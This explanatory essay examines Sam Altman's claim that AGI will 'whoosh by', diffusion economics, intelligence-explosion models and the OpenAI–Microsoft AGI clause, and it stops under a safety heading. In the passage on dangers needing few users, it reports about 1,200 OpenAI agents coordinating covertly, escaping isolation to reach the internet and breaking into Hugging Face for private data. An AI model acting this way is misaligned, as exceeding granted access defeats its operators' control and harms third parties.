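# Sam Altman's claim that AGI will arrive soon and matter less than expected

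## What did Altman say at DealBook, and where does "whoosh by" come from?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most of the work people do. On 4 December 2024, at the DealBook conference in New York, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and matter much less. He expected the larger effects to come later, on the way to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. Commentators often summarize his prediction by saying that AGI will "whoosh by".

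Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter, a short statement of the company's principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not mention superintelligence. The episode notes to The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), the podcast version of the DealBook interview, use a stricter definition, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. On either definition, AGI sounds like something that ought to upend an economy, which makes Altman's prediction that it will matter less than expected odd.

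### The interview

Andrew Ross Sorkin, the founder of DealBook, the New York Times's business-news operation, interviewed Altman before a live audience at Jazz at Lincoln Center. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $157 billion, and according to *OpenAI's Altman* (McKay, 2024), ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users. They discussed the launch of ChatGPT, whether progress in AI was slowing, Elon Musk, copyright and the prospect of becoming a parent.

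Altman made the AGI remark somewhere in the middle of the interview, probably in answer to a question about a contract. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, in a deal worth some $13 billion, and its rights under that deal would change once OpenAI declared AGI. In Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the remark comes directly after talk of tension between the two companies and of what would happen to the deal if OpenAI reached AGI. None of the press reports prints Sorkin's question, but Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* quotes the sentences that led up to the prediction. Altman said that OpenAI meant to treat AGI as a marker along the way, and that "we have left ourselves some flexibility because we don't know what will happen". The mention of flexibility makes more sense in an answer about a contract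 than in a forecast about technology. The quotation in Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* opens with "But", which also suggests that the widely circulated version starts partway through an answer.

Altman played down the friction with Microsoft. Keegan's *Sam Altman denies OpenAI's Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches* quotes him as saying "I don't think we're disentangling," though he admitted to some "misalignments". Altman's company had a financial stake in what counted as AGI, which is a reason to treat his forecast with caution but doesn't show that he made it up for the occasion. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) reported much the same view eleven months earlier. At Davos, unlike at DealBook, Altman played AGI down before the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, brought up the contract.

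### Five claims in one answer

*Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath's article in The Verge, gives the fullest account of the wording. It quotes both the AGI remark and a later one about the economy. The two remarks together contain five claims.

1. AGI comes sooner than most people expect. Altman gave no date on stage, and the claim is relative, so judging it takes some idea of what "most people in the world" thought in late 2024. Heath noted that Altman had recently hinted at 2025 and had said that existing hardware would do. What he forecast for 2025 in the interview itself was agents, meaning systems that can take on the kind of complicated task one would give a very smart person and work through it with a range of tools. Some of the coverage blurred this. A garbled repost of Variety's report, vandavasi.in's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says The Reach of AI 'Superintelligence' Will Be*,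 turns the agents into the first examples of AGI, and a digest of Deadline's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns Of Rapid Disruption From "Superintelligence", Talks Elon Musk* (2024) attaches a similar description to superintelligence. The passage as Keegan quoted it contains neither term.

2. AGI matters much less at first. The comparison is with what people expect, and Altman did not predict that nothing would happen. He said that "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" while "things grow faster"; Beebom also has him saying that the economy moves faster. The words "at first" are a gloss, but a fair one, because Altman went on to say that "in the first couple of years, maybe not that much changes". Windows Central printed the key line as "it won't matter much less", which turns it upside down. That must be a slip, since the same article describes the expected impact as "surprisingly little".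 The claim does sit awkwardly with the charter, in which OpenAI expected AI to have a broad effect on society even before AGI.

3. Many of the safety concerns do not arise "at the AGI moment". Altman said "a lot of" the concerns, not all of them, and counted OpenAI among those who had raised them. In 2023 the company had published a post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which Beebom set against the new remark: it warned that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The charter is older and puts one danger earlier still, in a race during "late-stage AGI development" that leaves no time for precautions. At DealBook Altman moved much of the danger to the other side of AGI. McKay took him to mean that the worst of it may lie on the road to superintelligence, which is the natural reading, although the quoted words only imply it.

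4. A "long continuation" leads from AGI to superintelligence. Altman did not say how long. He had recently put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, however, and three thousand days is a little over eight years. On his own numbers, then, "long" means years and probably not decades. The claim is at odds with a sudden leap, in which the first AGI improves itself into a superintelligence within weeks. At Davos he had called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a better model every year.

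5. Economic disruption starts late and then becomes more intense than people expect. It starts late, Altman said, because "there's a lot of inertia in society": people, firms and institutions are slow to change what they do. The evidence for the second half is thinner. Heath quotes only "And then maybe a lot changes". The stronger version, that the disruption will exceed expectations once it comes, appears as paraphrase in Video Highlight and in the digest of Deadline, and vandavasi.in has something close to it. With several accounts agreeing, Altman very likely said it, though the exact words remain uncertain. People who repeat the forecast tend to drop this half, and without it a prediction of delay turns into a prediction that AGI is no great matter.

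Some of these claims could be true and others false. AGI might arrive early but disrupt the economy at once, or it might arrive early, change little, and never lead to the upheaval Altman expected later. He also hedged heavily, calling the timing "my guess" and attaching a "maybe" to both halves of his remark about the economy, which makes his predictions hard to prove wrong.

### Jobs, safety and governments

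Altman expected a good deal of job turnover, as in earlier technological revolutions, but was confident that people would find new things to do. The reports include no argument from him for this beyond that precedent.

Safety took up more of the conversation. Sorkin asked whether Altman had any faith that "the government, or somebody" would work out how to avoid the existential threats from superintelligent systems. "I have faith that researchers will figure out to avoid that," Altman replied, according to Morrow's CNN article, *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not...*. He said the smartest people in the world would work on a set of technical problems, conceded that he was "a little bit too optimistic by nature", and added that deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies modern AI, could help solve those problems.

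Altman said that even a technically safe superintelligent model would call for governments to coordinate globally. "I assume we'll rise to the occasion," he said, "but it seems challenging." Morrow objected that this was a lot to assume, since international policymaking is slow and often fails altogether. The objection is a good one, because if much of the danger lies between AGI and superintelligence, what happens in that period matters more than anything else in the forecast, and Altman offered mostly confidence about it.

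He did offer one method, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases systems in steps so that the public can adapt and OpenAI can learn how people use them and what goes wrong. "We need to start while the stakes are lower," he said, according to McKay. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's record with ChatGPT, which he said most people now regard as acceptably safe. The method depends on the fourth claim, because learning from each release works if capabilities grow gradually over a long period, and much less well if they jump.

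### The phrase

Altman does not seem to have said "whoosh" at DealBook. The word does not appear in the quotations in The Verge, Beebom, CNN or Sherwood News, which ran Keegan's report, or in Video Highlight's summary of the whole recording. This isn't proof, because a summary can omit a single word, but at least one outlet would probably have quoted such a catchy phrase.

Altman expressed the idea before he used the phrase "whoosh by". VentureBeat reported that at Davos in January 2024 he said AGI "will change the world much less than we all think", and that when it came "the world will freak out for two weeks" before people went back to their lives. By then he was also drawing on the Turing test, the old proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. When he posted about the test in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quickly replied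 with *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, which denied that AI had passed it.

The word "whoosh" appeared in connection with AGI in November 2024, a month before DealBook, in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. The article reported on Altman's appearance on 20VC, a podcast hosted by the investor Harry Stebbings. Altman imagined people saying in five years that "the AGI moment came and went", and he expected society to change "surprisingly little". He compared this with the Turing test, which people had thought was far off and which computers then passed without much consequence. The reporter wrote, outside quotation marks, that the test "went whooshing by", and the headline applies the phrase to AGI. The reporter was probably echoing Altman, who used the same words about the test a year later, but the article alone doesn't confirm this.

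The phrase "whoosh by" omits part of the longer quotation from 20VC. Altman also predicted an "unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself", with new discoveries across the sciences. He expected the AGI moment to pass unnoticed partly because so much else would be going on.

The mix-up with DealBook probably comes from Windows Central's article on the DealBook interview. In it, Windows Central noted that Altman had previously indicated AGI "would whoosh by", then quoted his 20VC remarks. A hurried reader could easily take all of it for one set of remarks.

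Altman clearly applied "whoosh" to AGI in October 2025, on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, shows two uses of the word. Altman first says that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by", and that the world "freaked out" for a week or two and then carried on, which is almost word for word what he had predicted for AGI at Davos. Later, one of the hosts, Erik Torenberg, asks whether people should be less "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is near and will change everything) after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some of them. Altman replies, "AGI will come. It'll go whooshing by." He says the world will change less than one would think it should, because people and societies adapt far better than anyone expects, and that the change will be "more continuous than we thought".

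In the same interview, Altman nevertheless called AI that can do science "a real change to the world" and expected models to make important discoveries within two years. He also expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology". He wanted careful safety testing only for extremely superhuman models, which matches his DealBook claim that much of the danger comes after AGI.

By December 2025, Altman was describing AGI's arrival in the past tense. He proposed on the Big Technology podcast that everyone simply agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

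## Why might AGI change little at first, and does the argument hold?

At DealBook, Altman gave society's inertia as his one reason for expecting a slow start. Six months later he published a fuller case in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay on his personal blog. He opens by announcing that "the takeoff has started" and observing that the world is so far much less weird than one would expect. Together, the essay and his interviews offer an argument for why AGI could arrive without much upheaval.

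Altman writes that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". On such a curve, AGI is a point that somebody chooses to label. A slightly weaker system came just before it and a slightly stronger one will come just after, so nothing special has to happen on the day it arrives. He asks readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with how the next five years actually felt.

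He then argues that people soon get used to what AI can do. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." The Turing test is his favorite example of this. The last part of the argument is inertia, since capability that nobody uses changes very little. On the a16z podcast, Altman described an immense "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. He said most of the world still thinks about what ChatGPT can do, while programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, know that AI can do far more.

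Altman tends to conflate inertia, where little changes because few people have put the technology to work, with adaptation, where a great deal may have changed but people have stopped remarking on it. The essay relies on adaptation. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away" and still thinks people can adapt "to almost anything". He also writes that society "adapts quickly", which seems at odds with his remark about inertia. The two claims are consistent only if feelings adjust in weeks while firms and laws take years. He was less confident in May 2024, when he worried about whether society could adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes AGI would bring, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024).

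The smooth curve supports the argument less than it seems to, because a smooth curve can be very steep and smooth progress can have abrupt effects. An employer whose AI does 95% of a job still needs a person for the rest, but may need nobody once the AI does 100%. Altman himself allows that the pace could change. He calls today's use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says that progress would be "quite different" if a decade's research took a year or a month. The argument therefore depends mainly on inertia, for which there is a good deal of independent evidence.

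### How long technologies take to spread

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. His fellow economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that Edison's generation had the lightbulb by 1879, yet at the turn of the century only 3% of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Steam engines still provided around 80%, according to Devine (1983). Electricity overtook steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors made up about 78% of capacity.

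David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in the gains from factory electrification to old factories that still worked. Owners had built them around steam or water power, and scrapping them did not pay. Many added electric motors to the existing layout, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Firms could then build light, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Making these changes usually required a new building. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper after 1914–17, which helped.

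The productivity figures follow the pattern Altman predicts for AI, with slow growth and then a surge. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by over 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute the surge only partly to electricity. The end of mass immigration from Europe had also made labor scarce, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and firms reorganized work as well as machinery. A late surge is therefore possible but not automatic. IMF (2025) describes similar reorganization with other technologies, since steam required moving workers into factories and computers required changing how firms ran their administration.

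AI needs no new buildings in most offices, so the comparison could mislead. Two Princeton computer scientists have made the case for slow diffusion with AI specifically in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect transformative effects to take decades, and distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, each with its own timescale. A set of slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path into four stages:

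- Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model.
- Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Here reliability is often the obstacle, because a model that usually succeeds may still be useless to a customer who needs it to succeed every time.
- Individuals learn to use the product.
- Organizations, laws and norms change to suit it.

A model that passes the bar exam has completed only the first stage, because lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. Narayanan also uses the example of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and this does not seem to be because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

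Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) responds to the objection that software spreads instantly by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but most of them may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. The slides also report that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which translates into a rise in labor productivity of less than one percentage point. These early figures show that the gap between access and use can be wide, but it may narrow.

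Narayanan and Kapoor support Altman's forecast of a delay, but they do not expect the upheaval he predicts will follow, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Electrification is a better precedent for a slow start followed by a surge.

### An illustration

AI's early effect on the economy depends heavily on how fast people adopt it. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI can cut costs by 30% on tasks that account for 40% of an economy's output. Once everyone uses it, the gain is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. If adoption is 5% after two years, the gain so far is 0.05 × 12%, or 0.6%. That is about 0.3% a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth.

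The same AI technology would add an average of about 0.6 percentage points a year to economic growth if adoption took 20 years, and about three points a year if it took four. Adding three points would more than double the growth of a rich economy that normally grows 2% a year.

The calculation holds the 12% fixed, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Factory owners gained most from electricity after they redesigned their factories, so the possible gain grew with adoption. AI systems also improve while firms are adopting them. Both effects shift the gains toward later years, as Altman's forecast requires.

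### The Turing test did no work

Altman's favorite comparison fails because the public's calm after AI passed the Turing test is poor evidence of how an economy would respond to AGI. Passing the test takes only a convincing conversation, while AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it could do most paid work.

AGI would also change the numbers in the illustration. Suppose AI can do tasks worth 60% of output and cut their cost by 80%. The full gain is then 48%, and 5% adoption yields 2.4%, four times as much as before at the same level of adoption. AGI might speed up adoption too, because a system with the abilities of a good employee could take over an existing job and help with the reorganization, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

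The best reply is that many obstacles lie outside the technology. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They find that AI rarely speeds up the steps that hold a workflow back, because earlier software has already sped up much of what software can. The remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation or the need to get many parties to agree, and a smarter model does not remove them.

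That reply explains why growth would not jump overnight, but it doesn't show that AGI would matter little. Some forecasters expect slow growth for a different reason. In a podcast recorded in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil predicted that the first sustained growth above 5% a year, in America or globally, was more than 30 years away, while Matthew Barnett predicted 10 to 15 years. Much of Erdil's delay came from his expectation that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. As evidence, he cited a model that needed some 72 hours to get through one early stretch of a Pokémon game. That evidence is now out of date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

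Barnett thought there was a 70 to 80% chance that AI would push economic growth above 30% a year if it were as good as people at everything and cheap enough to run. He expected most of the value to come from ordinary labor across the economy rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists. On that view, AGI would matter enormously once it existed. Altman's forecast is much more likely to be right if AGI means something weaker than the charter's definition.

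### Research inside a laboratory

The economy is slow to change because millions of people have to alter what they do. An AI company that uses its own models for research has far fewer people to persuade, which casts doubt on Altman's claim of a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

The worry goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, it "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and uses the process's modern name, recursive self-improvement. He applies the term to any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even when people still do most of the work.

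*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways the loop can work. AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks. It can also become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more research labor on the tasks it already does. If the two effects are strong enough, progress accelerates even when the company adds no chips or human researchers.

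AI research is an unusually easy place for AGI to start having an effect. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, note that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own workflows well. These companies can also almost immediately start using an improved model to help develop the next one.

A second illustration shows what this could do to Altman's timetable. Suppose that research speed doubles after each year's worth of progress, measured at the original pace. The first year's worth takes a year, the next takes six months, and the one after that three. Five years' worth takes

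1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 1.9 years.

Eight years' worth, roughly the three thousand days of Altman's estimate for superintelligence, would take just under two.

Diminishing returns could prevent this. If each year's worth of progress also takes twice as much research as the one before, the added difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and five years' worth of progress takes five years. If speed rises by only 20% at each step after allowing for harder problems, the same progress takes about 3.6 years. The dispute is largely over which case is closest to the truth.

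Chan and colleagues express the balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

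It is a big assumption that nothing else would get in the way. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and researchers need computing power to test ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone probably cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

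Training time also matters to the mathematics of runaway growth. A common model makes the rate of improvement proportional to a power of current capability, dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is exponential when p is 1, but when p is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which hardly anyone takes literally. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because people or AIs have to design, train and test each new system. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each one adds. A true runaway would require the length of a step to shrink rapidly toward zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

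This limit is real, but it is not enough to support the claim of a long continuation. If each year's worth of progress in the illustration takes at least three months, five years' worth takes 2.25 years instead of 1.9. Ord himself finds that growth can still be faster than exponential without running away to infinity. The curve could look smooth, as Altman says, and people could still have very little time.

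Narayanan and Kapoor reply differently, arguing in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because AI cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. Narayanan adds that AI has used up most of what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of their essay, raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. This argument is persuasive for driving or medicine, where AI has to learn from the world outside the laboratory, but least persuasive for AI research, where the work happens in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

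AI could therefore advance much faster in the laboratories than the economy adopts it. Firms might still be reorganizing around one generation of AI while its developer was already running a system several generations ahead. Altman would be right that daily life had barely changed, but people could not tell from that how long they had to prepare.

### Dangers that need few users

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes a danger that grows with adoption, in which a small flaw in a system's goals can do a great deal of harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. Other dangers need only one capable user. A group that used AI to design a dangerous virus would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt the technology, but the defense would depend on large institutions. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture,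 distribute and administer vaccines. Institutional inertia would therefore slow the protection more than the threat.

A single developer's systems can also cause trouble before any customer uses them. In 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests that they were meant to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The incident did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting the agents, though it was not a catastrophe.

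Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is resilience. They hold that harm arises when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which leaves many points to intervene. Narayanan also argues that restricting AI to a few organizations makes matters worse, because the eventual shock is more sudden. Resilience may work well in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws about as fast as attackers can find them. Chan and colleagues accept that the two sides could keep pace. But "deployment" has to include use inside the laboratory, and resilience has to spread through the same slow institutions as everything else. Inertia is a good reason to expect AGI's economic effects to be delayed, but it doesn't support Altman's claim that many of the safety concerns will be delayed too. That claim would need a separate argument that AGI-level systems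 are too weak, or too well controlled, to do great harm.

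## Did Altman change what AGI means, and did OpenAI stand to gain?

Heath argued in The Verge that Altman had lowered the bar for AGI, and that OpenAI now used "superintelligence" for what its leaders had once called AGI. The Verge had also heard that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result AGI. The Verge's podcast episode *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024), from the same week, described the remark as an "about-face" after years of claims that AGI would reshape society.

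Altman could expect less of AGI without redefining it. He expected less at DealBook, but he gives no definition in any report of the event. Heath inferred a new definition from the smaller effects Altman predicted. Heath also attributed to the charter the claim that AGI would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", but the charter defines AGI differently. Comparing what OpenAI and Altman have said over the years is a fairer test of whether the definition changed.

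### From "smarter than humans" to "okay, fine"

OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". That is arguably harder to meet than the charter's definition, since a system might do most paid work without being generally smarter than people. OpenAI had therefore published two definitions well before DealBook.

The post partly supports Heath. OpenAI hoped that AGI would elevate humanity by "turbocharging the global economy", which sounds grander than a world that mostly goes on as before. But OpenAI also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and thought progress might continue from there at the past decade's rate for a long time. So Altman's idea of a "long continuation" was nearly two years old when he mentioned it to Sorkin. The main difference is that in 2023 OpenAI also warned that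 an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", a possibility Altman didn't mention in his DealBook remark.

In July 2024, Fortune (2024) described a five-level scale, first reported by Bloomberg, that OpenAI had drawn up to track its progress toward AGI. The scale starts with chatbots and ends with AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Altman later told Bloomberg that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). He hoped the levels would give a more specific account of progress than a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI.

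That Bloomberg interview appeared in January 2025, a month after DealBook. In it Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" but predicted that someone would probably develop it during Donald Trump's presidential term. At about the same time, he wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that the company was now beginning to aim for superintelligence, and noted that it had earlier described its mission as building AGI, not superintelligence.

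One headline about the interview showed the same sloppiness. Altman said a new model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a pass mark of 85%. PYMNTS said in its headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold", although a good score on one test doesn't meet either of OpenAI's definitions.

Altman had given up on the term AGI by December 2025, when Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him for the Big Technology podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. "We never defined that," he said of AGI, in the passage that Windows Central quotes. He proposed that everyone say "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and move on to superintelligence. His test for superintelligence was whether a system could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI.

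If "we" means OpenAI, the claim that it never defined AGI is false, because its charter and its 2019 contract with Microsoft both define the term. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Altman's own appeal, eleven months earlier, to AGI as traditionally understood. He may have meant the much weaker claim, which is true, that nobody had defined AGI precisely enough to tell when it had arrived.

Altman's test for superintelligence supports part of Heath's charge. In 2024, the last step on OpenAI's scale of progress toward AGI was doing the work of an organization. In 2025, Altman made running a major company a test for superintelligence. The new test is harder, because the system has to outperform the best executive using AI, but it involves much the same kind of work.

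He was also willing to call systems AGI despite a large gap in their abilities. According to *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, The AI Corner's summary of the interview, he conceded that current models cannot notice something they don't know, learn it overnight and come back better. In their favor, he cited an OpenAI test in which the company's latest model matched or beat human experts about 74% of the time. But doing well on separate pieces of work is not the same as outperforming people at most jobs, and a system that never learns from experience is hard to call "generally smarter than humans". Heath's charge was premature in December 2024, when Altman had changed his emphasis more than his definition, but it was largely right a year later.

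### The AGI clause

The definition of AGI mattered more to OpenAI than to its rivals because its contract with Microsoft depended on it. In 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than a non-profit could easily raise, so it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced then that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a phrase that Willison (2026) traces through the company's later statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The aim was to keep AGI out of commercial hands and under the control of the non-profit's board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024).

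The clause was part of a deal in which Microsoft supplied money and computing power and in return could sell products built on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's access ran through 2030, and Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* describes a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board as the only risk to that access. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website as saying that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that its licenses to Microsoft excluded such a system. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would also have lost the older models, but even if it had kept them, they would soon have fallen behind newer ones.

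The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI in almost the charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, in The Verge's trial coverage. That wording leaves much open to dispute, including which work counts and how to measure it. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this from documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison reproduces the passage.

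The financial test made the clause much harder to use. TIME reported that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029. The board still had some leeway, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate $100 billion, and the decision remained at the board's "reasonable discretion". But if the board had declared AGI in early 2025, it would have had to explain how a loss-making company owned a system capable of earning that much.

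The two companies rewrote the terms twice, in October 2025 and April 2026.

| | Until October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | The announced terms require no decision |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
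| Exclusive license | Until AGI | Until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Could end with AGI, according to Heath | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft had worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). The October agreement removed the worst danger for Microsoft because, under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep the models whatever the panel found. Neither company explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

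OpenAI still stood to gain from AGI under those terms. Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI hoped for annual revenue of $100 billion by 2029. On those figures, a verified declaration of AGI would have stopped new obligations of about $20 billion a year. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive license and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

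Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, they stopped tying payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and said it had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

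### Motive

The documents and testimony show that OpenAI had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. According to Beebom, The Wall Street Journal had reported before the trial that OpenAI executives saw this clause as leverage.

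The claim that Altman talked AGI down to use this leverage is an inference. Beebom attributes it to "many analysts" without naming any. It is plausible because the board had to exercise reasonable discretion, and a declaration would look more reasonable if the public already expected AGI to be modest. A credible threat to declare AGI could help OpenAI a good deal even if it never carried it out.

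Two days after the DealBook interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause. OpenAI wanted more investment, and investors have little reason to pay for a technology they will lose once it succeeds. Data Center Dynamics quoted Altman as saying that at the start OpenAI had not expected to sell products, or known that the capital it needed would "turn out to be so huge". The talks about removing the clause count against the idea that he was about to declare AGI. He could still have been bargaining, because Microsoft would pay more to remove a clause that OpenAI seemed ready to invoke.

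Later events don't fit the contract theory well. OpenAI never invoked the clause, and its leaders used the word AGI more freely as it came to matter less in the contract. Altman said "okay, fine, we built AGIs" two months after the panel had taken away OpenAI's power to decide alone. Brockman declared "Welcome to the AGI era" when the word no longer affected payments to Microsoft. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which is a simpler explanation for a slogan at a product launch. But a company might also avoid a word while it has legal force and use it freely afterward, so money may still have shaped OpenAI's definition.

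Beebom suggests that Musk's lawsuit was another motive, because Musk claimed that OpenAI's control of AGI without adequate safeguards could be catastrophic. Playing down AGI's dangers would help OpenAI answer that claim, but loosening the definition of AGI would not, because OpenAI would then control an AGI sooner.

### The criticism on safety

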